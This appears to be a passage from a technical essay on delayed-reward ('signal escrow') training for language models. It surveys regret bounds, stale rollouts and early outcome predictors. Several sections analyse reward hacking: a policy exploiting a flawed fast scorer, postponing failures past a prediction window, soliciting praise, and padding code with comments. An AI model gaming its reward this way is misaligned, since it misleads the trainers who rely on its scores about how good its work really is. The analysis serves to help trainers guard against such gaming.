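A trainer can change the policy, see the results and respond about 12 times a year with a 30-day window, and about 1,750 times with a five-hour cycle like Cursor's. The difference matters most when fixing one problem exposes another. The fast scorer might have five flaws, each of which the policy finds only after training has stopped it from exploiting the previous one. Late results would then take at least five months to reveal all five with the 30-day window, and about a day with the five-hour cycle. Settling a new batch every day doesn't speed this up, because each batch still shows what the policy did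 30 days earlier.

The data also go stale while the trainer waits, and how stale they get depends on how much the policy changes, not on how many days pass.

Storage grows with the number of rollouts per day multiplied by the window. A system that produces a million rollouts a day and waits 30 days has 30 million open entries. At 10,000 tokens per rollout and 8 bytes to store each token and its probability, the ledger takes up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Storage becomes a constraint only if the control event needs much more than text. Saving a one-gigabyte snapshot of the computer each program ran on would bring the total to 30 petabytes.

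Variable delays make little difference to this. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) bound the largest number of results outstanding at once in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. If a learner makes one decision per round for 10,000 rounds, and independent random delays average 100 rounds, the expected peak is at most about 180, even though a single result may take far longer than 100 rounds.

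A policy can keep collecting samples while it waits for outcomes, so a delay doesn't have to reduce the number of samples. An advertising system, for example, shows ads to other people while it waits to see whether the first person clicks. At 1,000 rollouts a day and a 30-day window, 335,000 of a year's 365,000 rollouts have settled by the end of the year. A trainer that collected one day's rollouts and then paused for 30 days would settle only about 12,000. Raj's waiting trainer took 26 times as long as the others because it paused like this. Pausing makes sense only when each attempt is expensive or an unconfirmed policy could do serious harm.

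### What delay does to regret

Theorists measure the cost of delay by regret, which is the reward a learner misses because it doesn't know the best choice from the start. The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and later sees the reward for that action only. If μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the action picked in round t, then:

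regret = T × μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

If the best of ten advertisements earns 10 cents per showing and a learner averages 8 cents over 10,000 showings, its regret is $200.

Delay costs little when each action's average reward stays the same over time, which theorists call the stochastic case. Joulani and colleagues show this with a method that can use any ordinary bandit algorithm. Rewards go into a separate queue for each action as they arrive. When the algorithm selects an action, it takes a reward from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner repeats the action until a reward arrives. The order of the rewards doesn't matter, because they all come from the same distribution. The result is:

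regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum of Δᵢ × Gᵢ over all actions

Here Δᵢ is how much worse action i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of outstanding rewards for that action. The delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound. With ten actions, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, the standard algorithm UCB1 has a bound of about 9,950 after a million rounds if there is no delay. A delay of 100 rounds adds at most 90.

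Waiting slows learning more in the adversarial case, where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. With a fixed delay of d rounds, a simple method is to run d + 1 copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy receives the reward for its last action before it acts again. However, each copy learns from only a small part of the data. The method is also impractical for a language model, since a delay of 100 rounds would require 101 separate networks.

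In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016), Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues found a better bound and proved that no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The table applies the formulas to K = 10 actions, T = 10,000 rounds and a delay of d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Formula | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | √(KT) | 316 |
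| Delay, separate copies | √((d + 1)KT) | 3,178 |
| Delay, best possible | √((K + d)T) | 1,049 |

In the best bound, the delay is added to the number of actions instead of multiplying it. Regret is still 3.3 times as high as without delay, and the learner needs 110,000 rounds to reach the average regret per round that it would otherwise reach in 10,000. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast in the best-known results, where the extra regret stops growing in the stochastic case but keeps growing with the number of rounds in the adversarial case.

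Training with real outcomes probably falls between the two cases. Users, prices and software libraries change, so the same output may earn a different reward this month than last month, but they rarely change in the way that would hurt the learner most.

### Tasks with several steps

In an episodic problem, each attempt takes several actions, and each action affects what the learner faces next, so the problem is closer to an agent's rollout than a bandit is. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that delay again adds a fixed amount of regret when the environment stays the same. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, one of their methods has an extra term proportional to H²SA times the average delay.

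That result assumes that the learner receives all information about an episode late, including which states it visited. In signal escrow, the trainer sees the whole rollout immediately and waits only for the withheld part of the reward. In this case, Howson and colleagues expect the extra term to shrink to HSA times the average delay, and they prove it for one algorithm. For a 30-step task, the term would be 30 times smaller.

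They also compare two ways of using late results. Active updating changes the policy as soon as any result arrives. Lazy updating waits until the number of observations of some action in some state has grown by a set proportion, for example from 1,000 to 2,000. They tested both on a chain of up to 30 states, where the learner moves left or right and only the last state on the right has a reward. Average delays ranged from 0 to 500 episodes. The extra regret grew in proportion to the average delay, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best, although lazy updating came close when the required growth was small. This suggests applying settlements soon after they arrive. However, the experiments delayed information about the whole episode, and the theory assumes the reward function is known in advance, so neither covers a learner that has to wait to learn the rewards for its actions.

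*Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) studies a case that matches escrow better in this respect. The learner sees its own steps immediately and the resulting losses later, and the losses can change arbitrarily between episodes. Ignoring other factors, the paper's regret bound grows as √(N + D), where N is the number of episodes and D is their total delay. The best earlier bound grew as (N + D) to the power 2/3. For 10,000 episodes, each with a delay of 100 episodes, the new expression gives about 1,005 and the old one about 10,070. Without delay, the new expression gives 100.

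Most of these guarantees hold only if the delay doesn't depend on how good the work was. A fixed observation window meets this condition because every entry settles at the same age. An event-triggered schedule violates it because it reports failures before successes, as does a policy that learns to postpone its failures. Jin and colleagues let the delays vary arbitrarily but fix them in advance, so their proof also doesn't cover a policy that influences the delay.

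### Rewards that arrive in portions

No published regret bound appears to cover a partial holdback. The nearest results concern rewards that naturally arrive in several portions. In *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Temporally-Partitioned Rewards*, Romano, Agostini and colleagues (2022) describe a service that recommends playlists and measures success by how much of each song the user plays. Each song reveals part of the reward, so the service doesn't have to wait for the playlist to end.

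If the entire reward might come in the last portion, the learner can't judge the total from the early portions, and in the worst case it can do no better than with an ordinary delay. Romano and colleagues therefore introduce a condition called α-smoothness. Under this condition, the waiting period is divided into α equal parts, the rewards in different parts are independent, and no part can contribute more than 1/α of the maximum. In a playlist of 20 songs, each song can contribute at most a twentieth, so a user who skips the first ten can't give more than half the maximum. The lower bound on long-run regret is then 20 times smaller than without the condition.

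Their main algorithm counts the missing portions as zero and widens its margin of error to allow for what may still arrive. It outperformed methods for ordinary delays on artificial data and on a real playlist problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Generalized Temporally-Partitioned Rewards* (van den Broek, Litjens and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to other ways of spreading the reward over time and improves the upper bound in some cases.

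In signal escrow, by contrast, the early reward is only an estimate of the work's quality. A listener who has played ten songs has already given ten songs' worth of reward, but a program that has passed its unit tests may still turn out to be worthless, so the early reward sets no lower limit on the program's real value.

This difference can outweigh any loss from delay. In the running example, withholding 20% of the reward under release or forfeit gives the exploit an average reward of 0.84 and honest work 0.78. A learner that maximises the total reward therefore settles on the exploit, which passes the check 20% of the time instead of 90%. Over 10,000 rollouts it loses 7,000 successes, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate however quickly the verdicts arrive. A regret bound for this rule would have to limit both how misleading the fast score can be and how long the late result takes.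 Full correction avoids the permanent loss, but nobody seems to have extended the delay bounds to it.

### Why a single total can be harder to learn from than a late result

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, report a result that sounds more alarming than any of these bounds. They construct a family of two-step problems in which n numerical features determine the reward. If the learner sees a separate reward for each step, it can come within ε of the best policy in about n²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with n. For example, if every five extra features doubled the requirement, going from 50 features to 100 would multiply it by about 1,000, while n² would only quadruple.

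This is the lump-sum problem. Lateness doesn't cause it, because the total arrives as soon as the episode ends. Recording in the ledger where a failure occurred can reduce the problem, if the control event shows where that was.

The exponential gap is also a worst case. The same paper proves that when a problem has limited coverability, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many episodes as learning from separate rewards, where H is the number of steps. Limited coverability roughly means that a single collection of situations can represent what every candidate policy would encounter.

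### Staleness in language-model training

Language-model training already involves short delays. Normally, the trainer scores all the outputs from the current policy before updating it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that one slow prompt in a batch can hold up the update. Asynchronous training avoids this by generating new rollouts on some machines while others update the policy. By the time a rollout is used, the policy may be several updates ahead of the version that produced it. The book says the main difficulties are keeping training stable and preserving a useful learning signal.

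Methods that compare several answers to one prompt have an additional delay. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO can't update until every answer in a group is complete, so the ones that finish early become staler while they wait. Escrow has the same problem if verdicts arrive at different times. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, the last of four verdicts arrives after about 21 days on average, and the last of sixteen after about 34. Using a fixed window avoids this problem because all the verdicts in a group settle at the same time.

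In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how stale rollouts disrupt training on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use benchmarks. As rollouts grow staler, a few of them get very large importance ratios and dominate the update. A collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicted the resulting noise, which supports using it to decide when a settlement is too old. To reduce the noise, they lowered the learning rate as the effective sample size fell and chose a baseline that minimises the noise from stale data. On mathematics and general reasoning, training remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old.

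For an escrow, this stability can weaken the correction when the policy most needs it. In the earlier example, 1,000 stored rollouts had an effective size of only 77 after 40 updates, because the exploit had spread. If the learning rate fell in proportion, the settlement would have about a thirteenth of its normal effect. Lowering the learning rate protects training from an unreliable update, but it can't supply the information that the old rollouts lack.

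However, older data need not make learning worse. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method for old rollouts matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and learned more from each sample. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids staleness by letting generation and training overlap only while both use the same version of the policy. This increases throughput and gives comparable results, but it helps only with delays short enough to fit between two updates.

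All these lags are measured in updates, so their meaning in days depends on how often the policy changes:

| Time between updates | Updates in a 30-day window | Time taken by 128 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 4,320 | 21 hours |
| 1 hour | 720 | 5 days |
| 5 hours | 144 | 27 days |
| 1 day | 30 | 128 days |

In a 30-day window, a system that updates every five hours would make roughly as many updates as the 128 in that experiment, and one that updates every ten minutes would make about 34 times as many. Updates also differ in size, so the same number of updates can change the policy by very different amounts.

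The comparison is also weak because old rollouts in ordinary asynchronous training have rewards as accurate as those of fresh ones. In an escrow, the policy may spend the whole window moving towards an exploit because its fast scores are wrong. The outside world also changes over 30 days, even if the policy doesn't. Stability at 128 updates therefore shows that a learner can tolerate old data, but not that it can recover from a month of misleading rewards.

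The designer can reduce staleness by making fewer updates with larger batches. With the same number of rollouts per day, updating once a day instead of once an hour cuts updates in a 30-day window from 720 to 30. Joulani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that was slowed down enough achieved the best possible rate of improvement under delay. But the policy also takes longer to learn from the fast scores that are right.

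### Using early signs of the late result

The trainer can also use early signs to predict the outcome before the window closes, adjust the reward based on that prediction, and correct it at settlement. For example, a customer may ask in the first week about returning a television, or a program may crash on its second day.

In the running example, a three-day wait is enough for the predicted reward to be higher for honest work than for the exploit. Failures take 10 days to appear on average, so 26% of them have appeared by day 3. If half the rollouts are honest and half are exploits, 62% of those with no failure by day 3 will eventually pass the check. A predictor that uses only whether a failure has appeared by then gives 0.62 to rollouts without one and 0 to the rest. Its predictions average 0.61 for honest work and 0.49 for the exploit, whereas the fast scores were 0.20 higher for the exploit.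 The predicted lead of 0.11 for honest work is still much smaller than the true lead of 0.70.

Let m be the prediction and v the late result. If the trainer replaces the fast score with m on day 3 and adds v − m at settlement, the total is still v. The early indicator then shortens the period of misleading rewards without changing the final reward. If the trainer stops at m to save time, the reward no longer reflects failures that appear later. An exploit that never fails before day 3 would receive an average reward of 0.62, slightly more than honest work, so training would push the policy to postpone its failures.

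Customer praise is a poor indicator because the policy can learn to ask for it. An observed event that the policy can't easily cause, such as a crash report from an independent monitoring system, is safer.

### Learning which steps earned the reward

Other methods try to extract more information from each late result. RUDDER, for example, spreads a final reward over the steps that led to it. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, deal with tasks in which a reward covers a whole interval of steps and arrives only at its end. A traffic controller, for instance, can measure the average journey time but not the benefit of switching one light.

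Standard methods that learn from stored experience do badly on such tasks, even when an interval has only five steps. They estimate the value of an action from the current situation alone, but the reward also depends on what happened earlier in the interval, and the older policies that produced the stored experience acted differently in those earlier steps. The reward also jumps between zero and the total for the interval, which adds noise.

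Han, Ren and colleagues split the estimated value into two parts:

value = H(earlier steps in the interval) + C(current situation and action)

The first part accounts for the effect of what has already happened. The policy learns only from the second part, so differences in the past add less noise to its updates. In simulated control tasks with rewards every 15 to 20 steps, this method learned better than SAC, a widely used algorithm. The method assumes that the past doesn't change which of two continuations is better.

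A similar idea can help when rewards arrive late and aren't labeled with the actions that earned them. One of the four algorithms in *Policy Control with Delayed, Aggregate, and Anonymous Feedback* uses least squares to estimate individual rewards from totals. If two uses of action A produce a total of 4, and one use each of A and B produces 5, then A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. In the paper's experiments, three of the four algorithms found policies nearly as good as those learned from complete information. A trainer could use this method to estimate how much of a month's profit came from particular decisions, if the totals cover enough different combinations of decisions.

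The trainer needs to know the total reward before dividing it among a rollout's steps, so dividing it doesn't shorten the wait by itself. To save time, the trainer has to use settled rollouts to fit a model of which steps tend to lead to success, then score new rollouts with that model before their outcomes are known. The policy is then trained on predictions instead of outcomes. If successful programs in the settled rollouts happened to contain long comments, the model may credit the comments, and the policy can raise its score by writing more of them without improving its code.

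Chen and colleagues show that this can go wrong even without deliberate exploitation. If the learner first fits a reward model to the totals and then uses it to decide what to explore, it can get stuck collecting data that never expose the model's mistakes. In the worst case, no number of samples is enough. Their method avoids this by estimating the rewards and the long-term values together, and by rating uncertain options optimistically so that the learner tries them.

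Simulating outcomes, as Liang and colleagues do with their shops, also removes the wait, but it doesn't protect the trainer against any failure the simulator leaves out.

### Training on events that have already happened

In some tasks, a trainer can use real outcomes without waiting by going back to a date when the answer was still unknown. Turtel and colleagues did this in a forecasting experiment. They set a cutoff date for each yes-or-no question, and a program wrote the question using only news published before that date. The model also saw only news from before the cutoff, while a separate system used later sources to find out what had happened. They excluded articles without a clear publication date and used only events that were resolved after the end of the model's original training data, so that it couldn't remember the answer.

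The separate system, called the resolver, was a frozen version of another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It decided only whether the event had occurred. Because it was frozen and didn't receive the forecasts, the forecaster couldn't influence its answers. Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions that the resolver couldn't answer with high confidence. The resolver can still make mistakes, and they may not be random. For example, if it tended to answer "no" whenever it found little coverage, the forecaster would learn to underestimate the probability of obscure events.

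The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to the end of January 2025. Both test sets began in February 2025. One had 500 questions produced in the same way, and the other had the 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Each update used 32 questions, so one pass through the training set took 160 updates. The outcomes had taken between a few days and several weeks to arrive. If a live system waited two weeks for each batch's outcomes before the next update, 160 updates would take about six years.

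The logarithmic reward heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% receives −0.01 if the event happens and −4.61 if it doesn't. The table shows the Brier score, where lower is better, and the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
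| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training on outcomes helped much more than combining several forecasts from the untrained model. However, the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Calibration still improved a lot, and the improvement carried over to questions that people wrote independently of the training data.

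Training on past events keeps the real outcome, which the other remedies replace with a prediction unless they settle the reward later. But it provides no evidence of how the policy affects the world. One historical outcome can score any forecast of an event, because the forecast doesn't change whether the event happens. A new program has no historical outcome because nobody has run it, and last year's sales can't show what customers would have done with different advice. Past events also can't show how real users respond to a new exploit.

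For tasks of this second kind, a trainer could use old cases to improve the fast scorer instead of the policy. For example, records of past software changes show which ones developers later had to repair. A scorer trained to predict those repairs would give better immediate rewards from the start, but new programs would still have to be observed in use for a period.
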